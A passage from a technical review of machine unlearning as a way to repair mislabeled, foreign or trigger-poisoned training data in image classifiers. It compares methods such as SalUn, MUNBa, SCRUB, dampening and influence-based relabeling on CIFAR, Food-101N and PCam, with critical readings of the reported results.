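
where L<sub>random</sub> is the loss on the randomly labeled forget set, λ sets the weight of the retain set, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so parameters with a mask of 0 never move.

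Fan and colleagues tested SalUn on privacy deletion, where the deleted examples are correct. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 and measured the average gap from a retrained model on four scores, including test accuracy and a membership attack. The gap was 7.15 points for random relabeling alone and 1.15 for SalUn. When they deleted half of the data, the gaps were 6.65 and 2.65. Freezing more parameters left too much of the forget set's influence in the model, and freezing fewer removed too much.

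Santana and Cordeiro describe SalUn differently, as gradient ascent on the most salient parameters and ordinary training of the others, but they probably ran the original version. They gave SalUn a step size 130 times larger than the one they considered safe for gradient ascent, and SalUn's results nearly matched those of random relabeling.

### MUNBa: a compromise between two gradients

Methods that train on both sets can fail when the two gradients conflict or when one is much larger than the other. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, treat the choice of each step as a bargain between two players, one for forgetting and one for preservation. Let g<sub>r</sub> be the gradient for the retain set and g<sub>f</sub> the gradient for the forgetting objective, which improves as the model's loss on the forget set rises. Each player's gain from a step s is its inner product with that player's gradient.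 Nash's solution to such a bargain maximizes the product of the gains, or equivalently

log(g<sub>r</sub> · s) + log(g<sub>f</sub> · s)

over steps of limited length. Wu and Harandi derive an exact solution, which simplifies to

s = (g<sub>r</sub>/‖g<sub>r</sub>‖ + g<sub>f</sub>/‖g<sub>f</sub>‖) / √(1 + cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the gradients. In other words, the step points exactly halfway between the two directions, and its length is always √2, however large or small the gradients are.

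For example, let g<sub>r</sub> = (4, 0) and g<sub>f</sub> = (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (3.4, 0.8), whose inner product with g<sub>f</sub> is −1.4, so a step along it makes forgetting worse. The bargained step, (0.63, 1.26), has a positive inner product with both g<sub>r</sub> (2.53) and g<sub>f</sub> (0.63). The scheme fails only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In that case, Wu and Harandi add a little noise to the smaller gradient.

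The MUNBa paper proves that, for smooth losses and small enough steps, neither the forgetting objective nor the retention objective gets worse. This doesn't guarantee a correction, because a model that labels a mislabeled cat image "truck" satisfies the forgetting objective as well as one that labels it "cat". On the 10% deletion test, MUNBa's average distance from retraining was 0.97 points, against 1.24 for SalUn in the same experiments.

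### Five methods on noisy labels

Santana and Cordeiro compared gradient ascent (which they call NegGrad), fine-tuning, random relabeling, SalUn and MUNBa as ways to repair label noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, then gave each method every mislabeled example and ran it for ten epochs. They used a step size of 0.0001 for gradient ascent and 0.013 for the others, and did not tune it for individual conditions. Each CIFAR result is an average of three runs. On the Food-101N photographs, they trained the original model for 100 epochs and ran each method once.

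The table gives test accuracy for 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and for Food-101N, with the running time on Food-101N.

| | CIFAR-10, asymmetric | Food-101N | Food-101N, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 89.36% | 71.30% | 703 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 93.27% | 74.19% | 422 |
| Gradient ascent | 89.53% | 71.19% | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.79% | 72.84% | 36 |
| Random relabeling | 92.39% | 73.10% | 41 |
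| SalUn | 92.58% | 72.86% | 45 |
| MUNBa | 92.19% | 72.75% | 91 |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning recovered 88% as much accuracy as retraining. On Food-101N, retraining gained only 2.9 points, of which random relabeling recovered about 62% and fine-tuning about 53%. The four successful methods are within 0.35 points of one another, which is too close to rank them from a single run each.

Gradient ascent did slightly worse on Food-101N than the unrepaired noisy model, although Santana and Cordeiro write that all the methods substantially beat it. Much of this poor result comes from the step size of 0.0001, which hardly changes the model. A larger step risks the runaway growth that gradient ascent is prone to.

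Fine-tuning and random relabeling can be compared across more noise levels. The random labels come from all the classes, so on CIFAR-10 about one example in ten gets its true label by chance.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 87.9% | 89.0% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
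| Symmetric, 80% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 91.8% | 92.3% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Instance-dependent, 30% | 91.1% | 91.6% | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| Instance-dependent, 40% | 91.7% | 92.0% | 62.3% | 64.7% |
| Instance-dependent, 50% | 88.1% | 89.3% | 62.6% | 63.9% |

Random labels did better in all eight comparisons with instance-dependent noise, but several of the gaps are small relative to the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, the lead was 2.4 points and the standard deviation of fine-tuning was 3.1. Santana and Cordeiro suggest that instance-dependent noise puts systematic mistakes into the network's representation, and that training on the mislabeled images breaks these up better than training on other images. Random relabeling may also help because it keeps the images in training, so the network can still learn visual features from them.

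With 80% symmetric noise, random relabeling lost its advantage. The forget set has 40,000 images and the retain set 10,000, so most training labels are still wrong after relabeling. MUNBa did best on CIFAR-10 with 79.7%, about three points above fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, its lead over fine-tuning was within one standard deviation.

SalUn's mask made a large difference for privacy deletion but added little here. SalUn's accuracy was within 0.6 points of that of plain random relabeling at every level of closed-set noise except 80% on CIFAR-100, where it was 1.4 points lower, and SalUn took longer to run. A developer who only wants correct predictions can start with plain random relabeling.

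### When only some of the errors are known

Santana and Cordeiro also varied the identified fraction α from 25% to 100% for fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa, with symmetric noise of 20%, 50% and 80%. Accuracy rose steadily with α for all three methods on both CIFAR datasets, and even partial repair gave a substantial gain over the noisy model.

A low α leaves many wrong labels in the training data for these methods. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10 and α = 0.25, the retain set has 47,500 images, of which 7,500 (16%) are mislabeled. With 80% noise and the same α, 30,000 of the 40,000 retained images are mislabeled. One would expect a steady rise if each discovered error contributes separately to the repair. Random errors share no pattern that a method could use to correct the undiscovered ones, so the curves provide little evidence about faults that share a pattern.

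Santana and Cordeiro list among their contributions that the benefits of random relabeling and SalUn under instance-dependent noise persist when only some errors are known. The experiment does not support that claim, because it used only symmetric noise and did not include plain random relabeling. They also acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the forget set wrongly includes correctly labeled examples.

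### Images that belong to no class

In their open-set tests, Santana and Cordeiro replaced some CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, and some conditions also had closed-set errors. In the 30/30 condition, 30% of the training images had wrong labels and another 30% came from CIFAR-100.

| Closed-set / open-set noise | Noisy model | Retraining on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 30% | 95.11% | 93.77% |
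| 0% / 60% | 95.11% | 90.98% |
| 30% / 30% | 89.34% | 75.64% |

Retraining lowered accuracy every time. Santana and Cordeiro reason that the foreign images help the network learn useful visual features and do not contradict the labels of the real CIFAR-10 images. They add that removing the foreign images leaves much less data. They conclude that retraining is a poor target here and that a developer should first decide whether to unlearn. With 30% foreign images and no other errors, gradient ascent scored 95.03%, the best of the five methods, because it barely changed the model. Fine-tuning scored 93.31% and random relabeling 90.46%.

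The general idea is plausible, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. Retraining should use 20,000 correct images in both the 0/60 and 30/30 conditions, yet the scores differ by 15 points. The noisy model scores 95.11% with either 35,000 or 20,000 real CIFAR-10 images. The paper explains neither result, so the size of the loss from retraining is doubtful.

As Santana and Cordeiro also report, SalUn and random relabeling surpass retraining at 30/30, with 89.32% and 89.20%, but neither improves on the unrepaired model's 89.34%.

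The test images all belong to the ten classes, so the experiment cannot detect harm to inputs that fit no class, such as the placeholder pages in RVL-CDIP. A developer who keeps such pages in the training data under "advertisement" should expect the model to continue to classify them as advertisements. If users will submit inputs that fit no class, adding a class such as "other" may be better than deleting these images or leaving their labels unchanged.

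### Using the correct label

None of the five methods uses true labels, although the original CIFAR labels would have made this easy to test. The best evidence on using them comes from simpler models. In two-class logistic regression, if the model gives an example's recorded label probability q, deleting the example removes a loss gradient of size 1 − q with respect to the model's score, whereas correcting the label changes that gradient by 1. To a first approximation, correction therefore moves the model 1/(1 − q) times as far as deletion. In the ten-label example, q was 0.5 and correction moved the estimate twice as far. For a memorized label with q = 0.98, the factor would be 50.

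In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) looked for the fewest training labels that would have to change to reverse a given prediction. Their algorithm estimates the effect of relabeling each training example, ranks the examples, and adds up the effects until they are large enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. On film reviews, relabeling the top-ranked examples changed the predicted probabilities of 100 test reviews more than removing examples did.

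Yang and colleagues also flipped 1,000 of the 9,632 training labels in a hate-speech dataset. A model trained on the altered data classified the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. The algorithm traced the error to one short training example mislabeled as hate speech, and correcting that label before training fixed the prediction.

"Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction" claims in its abstract that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction". Retraining with the suggested labels flipped only between 39% and 87% of the test predictions, depending on the dataset and the features. The estimates help find influential labels, but a developer has to retrain or test to know that a correction works.

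Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, apply influence functions to repair. Earlier work used them to find harmful training examples and then discarded those or gave them less weight, and Kong and colleagues propose relabeling them instead. Warnecke and colleagues' label-correction update gives the underlying estimate. If t is a trusted example, z a training example and z̃ the same example with a new label, the loss on t changes by about

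−∇ℓ(t, θ*) · H<sup>−1</sup> · [∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − ∇ℓ(z, θ*)]

A negative value means the new label helps. Such a score can suggest labels without an annotator, but it favors the label that most improves results on the trusted examples, which may not be the correct one.

The approach is harder to use on a finished deep network. In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tracked how well influence scores detected mislabeled images in CIFAR-10N during training. The scores were effective only while the model also did well on clean validation data, and they became unreliable once it had fitted the noisy labels. More exact estimates of the parameter change did not solve the problem. Ye and colleagues attribute it to the second half of the calculation, which uses the slope of the validation loss at the current parameters to predict how that loss will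 change. If the loss curves sharply there, the slope predicts the change poorly even when the parameter change is exactly right. They tune the model on clean validation data until the validation loss is low and flat, then apply a modified influence formula at that point. A developer repairing memorized labels would therefore need clean data before choosing new labels.

Sugiura, Okamura and Yanai (2025), in *Removing Mislabeled Data from Trained Models via Machine Unlearning*, address the same situation with deletion. Their Japanese conference paper, *ミスラベルデータの忘却による学習済みモデルの汎化性能の向上手法の提案*, tests the approach on MNIST handwritten digits. The method uses the finished model to compute an anomaly score for each training example, then unlearns those flagged as suspicious. Unlearning examples known to be mislabeled improved accuracy on new digits, and detection worked when few examples were mislabeled.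 When the two steps were combined, detection got worse as the share of wrong labels grew, which limited the accuracy gain.

### What deletion loses and what a wrong correction adds

Deleting a mislabeled example also discards its image, which may be usable. The loss is small when errors are random and rare. With the 40% asymmetric noise in CIFAR-10, deletion removes 2,000 images from each of five classes, leaving 3,000 each of trucks, birds, deer, cats and dogs but 5,000 of every other class. The retrained model still gained almost four points of accuracy, so this much imbalance is tolerable.

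Deletion can lose more when errors are concentrated in difficult examples. The memos wrongly filed under "letter" in RVL-CDIP are probably the ones that look most like letters, and deleting them would remove the examples a classifier most needs to tell the two apart. Relabeling them as memos keeps that information. If annotators mislabel mainly dark and blurred photographs, deleting those photographs leaves a training set that is easier than the images users will submit.

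Giving a correctly labeled example a wrong label does more harm than deleting it. By the estimate for logistic regression, if the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.98, changing that label moves the model 50 times as far as deleting the example. The risk is largest when labels from an automatic filter are used without review. Only about half of the labels that confident learning flagged in ImageNet were wrong, so accepting every suggested label could have spoiled almost as many labels as it fixed.

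Consistent mistakes are worse still. If a reviewer misunderstands the difference between two categories, the relabeling errors all go in the same direction, and the model learns the misunderstanding. Yang and colleagues also found that flipping up to 30% of a model's training labels hardly reduced its accuracy, but fewer relabeled examples were then needed to reverse a prediction. A developer can therefore add new errors to an already noisy dataset without seeing much change in overall accuracy.

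A sensible rule is to relabel an example when a person has confirmed its correct label, and to delete it when the recorded label is only known to be doubtful. Random labels make sense mainly for confirmed errors whose true class nobody has recorded. Giving a random label to a correctly labeled example that was flagged by mistake nearly always introduces a new error.

### Why fine-tuning works here and fails on targeted poisons

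Fine-tuning nearly matched retraining on asymmetric noise, but in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments it did not remove the effects of targeted poisons. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the different results, and neither tested both asymmetric noise and targeted poisons.

The most natural explanation is that the retain set contains evidence against ordinary label errors but not against what the model has learned about the attacker's chosen truck. However, neither study measured how strongly the gradients from the retain set opposed the fault.

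The studies also measure different things. Fine-tuning can produce good average accuracy while leaving a memorized example almost untouched. After Fan and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned model still classified 99.4% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 94.8% for a retrained model. Its test accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than the retrained model's. Leftover memorization matters little in a test of label noise, because it affects training images that users will not submit again. A targeted attack is judged on a single photo, so any leftover effect on that photo counts as a complete failure of the removal.

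The last difference is the step size, which was 0.013 for Santana and Cordeiro and 0.001 for Pawelczyk and colleagues. Larger steps move the parameters further in the same number of epochs and may erase more of what the model memorized. Whether they would also remove a targeted poison is unknown. Testing both faults in the same network with the same settings would separate the effect of step size from that of the other two differences.

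## Retraining when only part of the bad data is known

When the identified fraction α is below 1, retraining on the retain set is not a reliable repair, because the new model also learns from the bad data that was missed. Suppose a developer has found 400 of the 500 white-pixel images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Retraining then uses 49,600 images, and 100 of them, about 0.2%, still carry the trigger. Goel and colleagues found that a model retrained on such a set still follows the trigger.

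Goel and colleagues extend the argument to exact schemes that avoid full retraining, such as sharding, in which the developer retrains only the models that were trained on a deleted example. Suppose there are ten shards of 5,000 images, with about 50 poisoned images in each. After the developer removes 400 of the 500 poisoned images, each shard has about ten left among 4,960 images, which is again 0.2%. Every shard has also lost images, so all ten models need retraining and the scheme saves no computation. The benchmark did not include a sharded scheme. Ten poisoned images may be too few for a model to learn the trigger, but the deletion procedure does not ensure that.

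### The benchmark

Goel and colleagues trained a ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 steps of 512 images (about 41 epochs), and a larger network, WideResNet-28x10, on CIFAR-100 and on PCam, the two-class set of lymph node images. For trigger poisoning, they altered 1% of the training data. For interclass confusion, they swapped half the labels of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and of maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. The swap affects 1% of the data in CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. It affects 10% in CIFAR-10, because smaller swaps gave less clear results. They tested only the trigger on PCam.

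One reason for choosing interclass confusion is that Lingam and others had shown that random label flips do the most damage when they involve only two classes. That result is about the best classifier that could be built from the data, so it doesn't depend on a particular network.

In each condition, the researchers raised α from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, drew the forget set at random from the bad examples, and ran everything with three random seeds. They compared retraining with four methods that need less compute. Fine-tuning continued training all layers on the retain set for 1,000 steps. SCRUB also ran for 1,000 steps but pushed the model away from its old outputs on the forget set only during the first 200. Selective synaptic dampening shrank parameters without further training.

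The bad-teacher method comes from Chundawat and others and uses two teachers. One is a frozen copy of the original model, with class probabilities p<sub>old</sub>. The other is a network with random parameters that nobody has trained, with probabilities p<sub>rand</sub>. The model under repair, p<sub>θ</sub>, starts as a copy of the original and minimizes

average over the retain set of KL(p<sub>old</sub> ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>) + average over the forget set of KL(p<sub>rand</sub> ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>)

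The model therefore keeps its old behaviour on the retain set and learns arbitrary outputs on the forget set. Both terms are a problem for correction. A triggered frog in the forget set, previously labelled "airplane", gets an arbitrary output when it should be labelled "frog". The 100 triggered images that nobody found are in the retain set, where the first term is lowest if the model still labels them "airplane", as the original does.

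### Corrected accuracy as α rises

The table shows each method's pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its change in retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 (averaged over all values of α), and its average running time. Before repair, retained accuracy was 90.5% for the poisoned model and 92.4% for the confused one.

| | Trigger poisoning | Interclass confusion | Retained accuracy, trigger | Retained accuracy, confusion | Minutes |
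|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No gain below α = 0.8 | Steady gain | +0.75 | +0.44 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Poor, behind SCRUB | Ahead of SCRUB | +0.97 | +0.79 | 10.5 |
| Bad teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 | +0.23 | 33.2 |
| SCRUB | Poor, ahead of fine-tuning | Behind fine-tuning | +0.69 | −3.27 | 16.9 |
| Dampening | Works from α = 0.1 | No gain | −8.94 | −1.63 | 1.8 |

No method repaired both the trigger and interclass confusion when the developer had found 80% or less of the bad data. Dampening removed the trigger when only 50 of the 500 poisons were known, because a few parameters seem to carry it, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine points. The other methods maintained ordinary accuracy when used against the trigger. On interclass confusion with CIFAR-10, however, SCRUB lost twice as much ordinary accuracy as dampening did, although Goel and colleagues write that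 the methods other than dampening maintain it.

Two of the methods were very sensitive to their settings. Dampening worked at every α with the right settings and failed with others. SCRUB removed the trigger only at high α and with particular settings. The researchers chose settings separately for each condition, so a developer who must choose them in advance may get worse results.

The curves for retraining differ because the two kinds of bad data leave different evidence behind. The table below shows the calculation for CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the share of images labeled "cat" that show dogs.

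| α | Triggered images left in training | Triggered images labeled "airplane" | "Cat" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | All | 50% |
| 0.5 | 250 | All | 33% |
| 0.8 | 100 | All | 17% |
| 0.9 | 50 | All | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | – | 0% |

Every swapped label the developer finds and removes makes the remaining cat and dog labels more reliable. At α = 0.5, two-thirds of the remaining "cat" labels are correct. Retraining on these more reliable labels improves the classifier, so corrected accuracy rises with α.

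Whether 450 or 50 triggered images remain after removal, they all have the same white pixels and the same label, and no correctly labeled frog image in the retain set has those pixels. The model therefore still learns to associate the pixels with the label unless too few triggered images are left. As α rises, corrected accuracy stays flat and jumps only when the number remaining is that small.

This account suggests that the number of poisons left matters more than α itself, so 80% is not a general threshold. Goel and colleagues also ran experiments with 100 and 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 0.2% and 2% of the data. Finding 80% of the poisons leaves 20 in the smaller experiment and 200 in the larger. They describe the trends as consistent across all three sizes, but they list only the 1% and 2% experiments when they say that methods other than dampening do poorly up to 80%. The smaller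 experiment confirms that an attacker does not need 500 images.

They also tested the models on the poisoned training images, scoring predictions against the true labels. The methods ranked in much the same order as on new images, and accuracy was higher overall. After dampening successfully repaired a model, the model classified most of the poisoned images correctly. A developer could use such a model to suggest the correct labels for bad examples that nobody has relabeled.

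### Regularity

In the REM paper, Schoepf and colleagues distinguish the two faults by regularity, meaning how much the bad examples resemble one another. Random label errors have low regularity, because nothing connects a cat labeled "truck" with a ship labeled "deer". Examples that share a trigger and a single wrong label have high regularity, and interclass confusion falls in between.

To measure regularity, they recommend the consistency score, which Jiang and others introduced in 2020. For ordinary data, the score of an example is the expected accuracy on it of models trained on random parts of the training set that exclude it. An example that other examples predict well has a high score. The version for bad data draws a random subset D<sub>n</sub> of n bad examples, leaves out the example (x, y) if the draw included it, trains a model f, and checks whether the model gives x its recorded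 label y:

C(x, y) = average over n of { average over r draws of Pr[ f(x; D<sub>n</sub> without (x, y)) = y ] }

Here n runs from zero to the total number of bad examples, and r is the number of random draws for each n. The label y is wrong, so a high score means the other bad examples are enough to teach the model this mistake.

Rough estimates show how the score separates the three faults. They assume that every training run also includes the clean data. This assumption isn't stated in the formula, but without it the score can't distinguish triggers from interclass confusion.

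- A frog with the white pixels, labeled "airplane": if the network needs 50 triggered examples to learn the trigger, it makes the mistake for every n from 50 to 500, and the score is about 0.9.
- A cat labeled "dog" in the interclass confusion test: if the model calls a cat "dog" as often as the training data does, the score is about 0.3.
- A cat labeled "truck" at random: the other errors give no reason to call this cat a truck, so the score is close to zero.

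The ordering is more reliable than the numbers. Schoepf and colleagues support the ordering by citing CIFAR-10 scores that Jiang and others had already computed.

Regularity determines how the undiscovered bad data affects retraining. When regularity is high, the model relearns the whole pattern from a few leftover examples, and the fault returns on every input that shows it, including the examples the developer removed. Finding half of the triggered images, for example, repairs nothing. When regularity is low, each leftover error affects only the prediction for its own image. If 1,000 training images have random wrong labels and the developer finds half, the retrained model memorizes the other 500 errors again. It never trained on the 500 removed images, so it classifies them like new photos and gets about 91% right. About 46% of the 1,000 images now get their true label, and each further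 discovery raises that share slightly. This fits the steady gains that Santana and Cordeiro measured under symmetric noise.

Random errors barely change predictions on new images, so the REM paper measures correction on the corrupted training images. Across its experiments, accuracy on those training images was correlated with accuracy on new affected images for triggers, but almost uncorrelated for random errors.

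### PCam and the case of two classes

On PCam, most results matched those on CIFAR. Retraining, fine-tuning and the bad teacher did poorly until the developer had found most of the poisoned images, and dampening worked at small α. SCRUB was the exception, improving greatly even when little of the poison was known. Goel and colleagues had predicted this.

SCRUB pushes the model away from "healthy" on a triggered scan of cancerous tissue, and because there are only two classes, this moves the model toward the correct label. The effect extends to undiscovered poisons because they carry the same trigger as the ones in the forget set.

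Retraining and fine-tuning don't gain from having only two classes, because neither pushes the model away from the wrong label. Both drop the identified images and train the model on the rest, which still includes triggered scans labeled "healthy".

SCRUB's training schedule may explain part of its weakness on CIFAR-10. After the first 200 steps, it spends 800 steps preserving the model on the retain set, about eight passes through data that still contains the undiscovered poisons. These steps could restore the trigger. But SCRUB worked on PCam with the same schedule, so the number of classes is probably the larger cause.

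### Later tests

Schoepf and colleagues reran the benchmark with more kinds of data. They reused Goel and colleagues' choice of corrupted images and many of their settings, so their work is more an extension than an independent replication. They added random label errors and tested three combinations of model and dataset: a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, a vision transformer on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with 1,000, and a ResNet on Imagenette (a small set of ten ImageNet classes) with 100.

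The table shows their combined score, which is accuracy on corrupted images multiplied by accuracy on clean images. Each score is an average over all three faults and ten values of α. The transformer and the Imagenette network had half the usual capacity.

| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | SVHN, transformer | Imagenette, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 13.8 | 51.0 | 24.7 |
| Retraining | 40.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 |
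| Fine-tuning | 35.5 | 54.1 | – |
| SCRUB | 24.6 | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| Bad teacher | 28.4 | 52.4 | 38.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.2 | 67.1 | 38.1 |

Gradient ascent never trains on the retain set, so it cannot relearn the trigger from undiscovered poisoned examples. It clearly beat retraining on the transformer, but its lead on the ResNet-9 was only 3.8 points, close to the standard errors of about three points. In the timing test on CIFAR-10, it took 0.2% of the original training time, but its ordinary accuracy was 85.9%, more than five points below the retrained model's. As the paper warns, the averages hide large differences, because gradient ascent failed on whole groups of conditions, mainly those with low regularity.

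The order was reversed on Imagenette, where retraining did well. Schoepf and colleagues explain that 100 corrupted images have less influence when some of them remain in training, so methods that use the retain set break down later on triggers. This supports the idea that the number of remaining poisons matters. Their own method, REM, had the best score in all three settings. It is covered in "Redirecting the fault into neurons that are then removed".

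Newatia and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with the benchmark. Their method, RELOAD, does not need the forget set itself. It saves the gradient of the loss on the full training set at the end of training and subtracts the gradient on the retain set, which leaves the gradient on the forget set. RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent along it. For each parameter, it computes the ratio

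|gradient on the forget set| / |gradient on the full training set|

with a small constant added to both parts to avoid dividing by zero. It resets the parameters with the lowest ratios to random values, on the view that these already fit the forget set well, and finally fine-tunes the model on the retain set until training converges.

The researchers poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images and report high corrected accuracy at every α, including 0.1. At α = 0.1, the last stage trains on 90 triggered images, which by the account above could teach the model the trigger again. Perhaps 90 poisoned images are too few to restore the trigger during fine-tuning, though they might be enough when training from scratch. The researchers did not test this.

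Newatia and colleagues also define an easier version of the problem, in which the developer corrects the identified examples and returns them to the training data. They say this is their only change to the settings of Goel and colleagues, but they also describe experiments without it, and they do not state which version produced the CIFAR-10 result. If RELOAD trained on corrected examples, comparing it with methods that only delete the found examples would be unfair.

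In Newatia and colleagues' experiments, the bad teacher did better than RELOAD on CIFAR-100 triggers, though it took much more computation. Goel and colleagues had found that it did poorly on both faults. Newatia and colleagues do not explain the difference. Random outputs on the forget set could break the link between the trigger and its label, and training on clean images could then restore the right classes, but the same would apply to the original benchmark.

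### Limits of the evidence

All these experiments use image classifiers that train in hours or less. The attacks are simple, using either one fixed patch of white pixels or one pair of confused classes. Goel and colleagues left out more complex attacks because existing methods already failed on these two. They point out that a serious test would include an attacker who knows the repair method and designs the bad data to survive it.

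The random forget set is the most favorable assumption. If an attacker used two triggers and a tip-off exposed only the source of one, the forget set would contain no examples of the other. Even with a high α, a method that generalizes well from the white pixels could then leave the second trigger intact.

Goel and colleagues leave open how many identified examples correction requires. Their results give one data point, in which dampening worked with 50 of the 500 triggered images identified. They also ask whether a developer could use the identified examples to find more of the bad data. If the developer in the 500-poison example could find the last 100 images that way, ordinary retraining would work again.

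## Finding the rest of the bad data from the part already found

Most methods for finding the remaining bad data do not use the examples already found. They work from the labels and the trained model, or from a wrong prediction. The known bad examples can still be used to test a method. If a filter flags 45 of 50 known bad examples, and those 50 are a random sample of the bad data, it probably flags about 90% of the unknown ones too.

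### Ranking the training data by suspicion

Confident learning, the filter that flagged 5,440 ImageNet images, works in four steps:

1. Split the training data into several parts, for example five. Train a model on four parts and record its class probabilities for the fifth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples labeled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
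3. Compare each example's probabilities with the thresholds. If the "cat" threshold is 0.7 and a photo labeled "dog" gets a "cat" probability of 0.8, count it as a probable cat.
4. Count the probable errors for each pair of classes, and remove or review that many suspicious examples.

Judged by the later re-annotation of ImageNet, the filter found at most about half of the errors there.

Confident learning works poorly against triggers, for the same reason that it misses systematic label errors. If each of the five parts contains 100 triggered images, every model trains on 400 of them, learns the trigger, and predicts the wrong labels given to the other 100.

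Loss ranking takes less compute. The developer sorts the training examples by their loss under the existing model and checks those with the highest loss first. This works while the model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, but fails once the model has memorized them. A copy of the model saved early in training therefore gives a better ranking than the finished one.

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had trained without it. It uses the influence function derived earlier for label correction:

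self-influence(z) = ∇ℓ(z, θ*) · H<sup>−1</sup> · ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The score is low for a typical cat, which the model can label from other cats, and high for a cat labeled "dog", which it has to memorize. For two-class logistic regression, the score simplifies to

(1 − q)² · (x · H<sup>−1</sup> · x)

where q is the probability the model gives the recorded label. The first factor is large when the model disagrees with the label, which is also what loss ranking detects. The second is large when the input x is unlike the rest of the data.

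Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested self-influence on 4,147 emails labeled spam or legitimate. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression, which was too simple to memorize the wrong labels. They then simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting the flipped labels. Over 40 repetitions, this found the flipped labels faster than checking by highest loss or at random.

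Memorization weakens the score in a deep network. When q rises from 0.3 to 0.98, the factor (1 − q)² falls from 0.49 to 0.0004. Self-influence should also be low for triggered images, because the other triggered images are enough to teach the model each one's label. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, found a similar weakness with correctly labeled images that break a misleading pattern, such as a seagull in a desert when most seagulls in the data appear at sea. When they used self-influence to flag these images, precision (the share of flagged images that were of this kind) was mostly below 25%. They explain that the desert seagull still shares features with other seagulls, so it does not clearly contradict what the model has learned. Precision improved when they computed the score after only five epochs, with a loss that favors easy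 examples.

The other common score measures how a training example affects the loss on a clean validation set. On the human-labeled CIFAR sets, which contain realistic label errors, Ye and colleagues found that the standard version detected wrong labels with an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.66. Their own version, computed after tuning the model on clean data, reached 0.91 to 0.97. The labels it suggested were also correct for 86% to 95% of CIFAR-10N training images, and for 71% on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes.

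A smaller study, *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026), starts from errors on test images. It relabeled 20% of the handwritten nines in MNIST as fours, kept only the fours and nines, and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the model got wrong. One threshold on this average flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others, which works out to a precision of about 96%.

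The method did much worse on chest X-rays, where the researchers flipped 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Flipped labels still tended to score higher, but many correct ones scored high too. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels. The researchers consider this more than expected by chance, but it is weak evidence. If a fifth of all labels were wrong, a random draw of ten would contain three or more wrong ones about a third of the time.

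### How much a filter leaves behind

Recall is the share of the bad data that a filter finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of the 50,000 images in a training set contain a trigger, and that the network learns the trigger from 20 images but not from 10. The developer has found 50 of the 500 in a random check and can use either of two filter settings to look for the other 450.

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
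|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | 450 | 4,500 |
| Triggered images among them | 405 | 441 |
| Precision | 90% | 9.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 98% |
| Clean images lost | 45 | 4,059 |
| Triggered images left in training | 45 | 9 |
| Trigger after retraining | Returns | Gone |

The strict setting fails to repair the model, although it is far better by most standards. The loose setting repairs the model but loses about 8% of the clean images. If the 500 bad examples were random label errors instead, the strict setting would be the better choice, because each remaining error would affect little more than its own image.

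The developer also has to estimate recall from the 50 known images. Even if the filter flags all 50, its true recall could be as low as 94% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would leave about 26 triggered images in the training data, enough to restore the trigger in this example. A small identified set is therefore useful for ruling out bad filters, but not for confirming that a filter's recall is high enough to remove a trigger.

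### Delta-Influence

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with a single input that the model gets wrong because of the attack, such as an image of a frog with the trigger added that is classified as an airplane. The developer need not have found any of the poisoned training data. The method looks for training images that support this prediction but stop supporting it when the input changes.

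Let t be the frog together with the predicted label "airplane". The support that a training image z gives to this prediction is

S(z, t) = ∇ℓ(t, θ*) · H<sup>−1</sup> · ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

which is positive if training on z made the prediction more likely. The calculation uses EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian that works for large networks. By itself, this score is a poor detector, because many clean airplanes also support the label "airplane".

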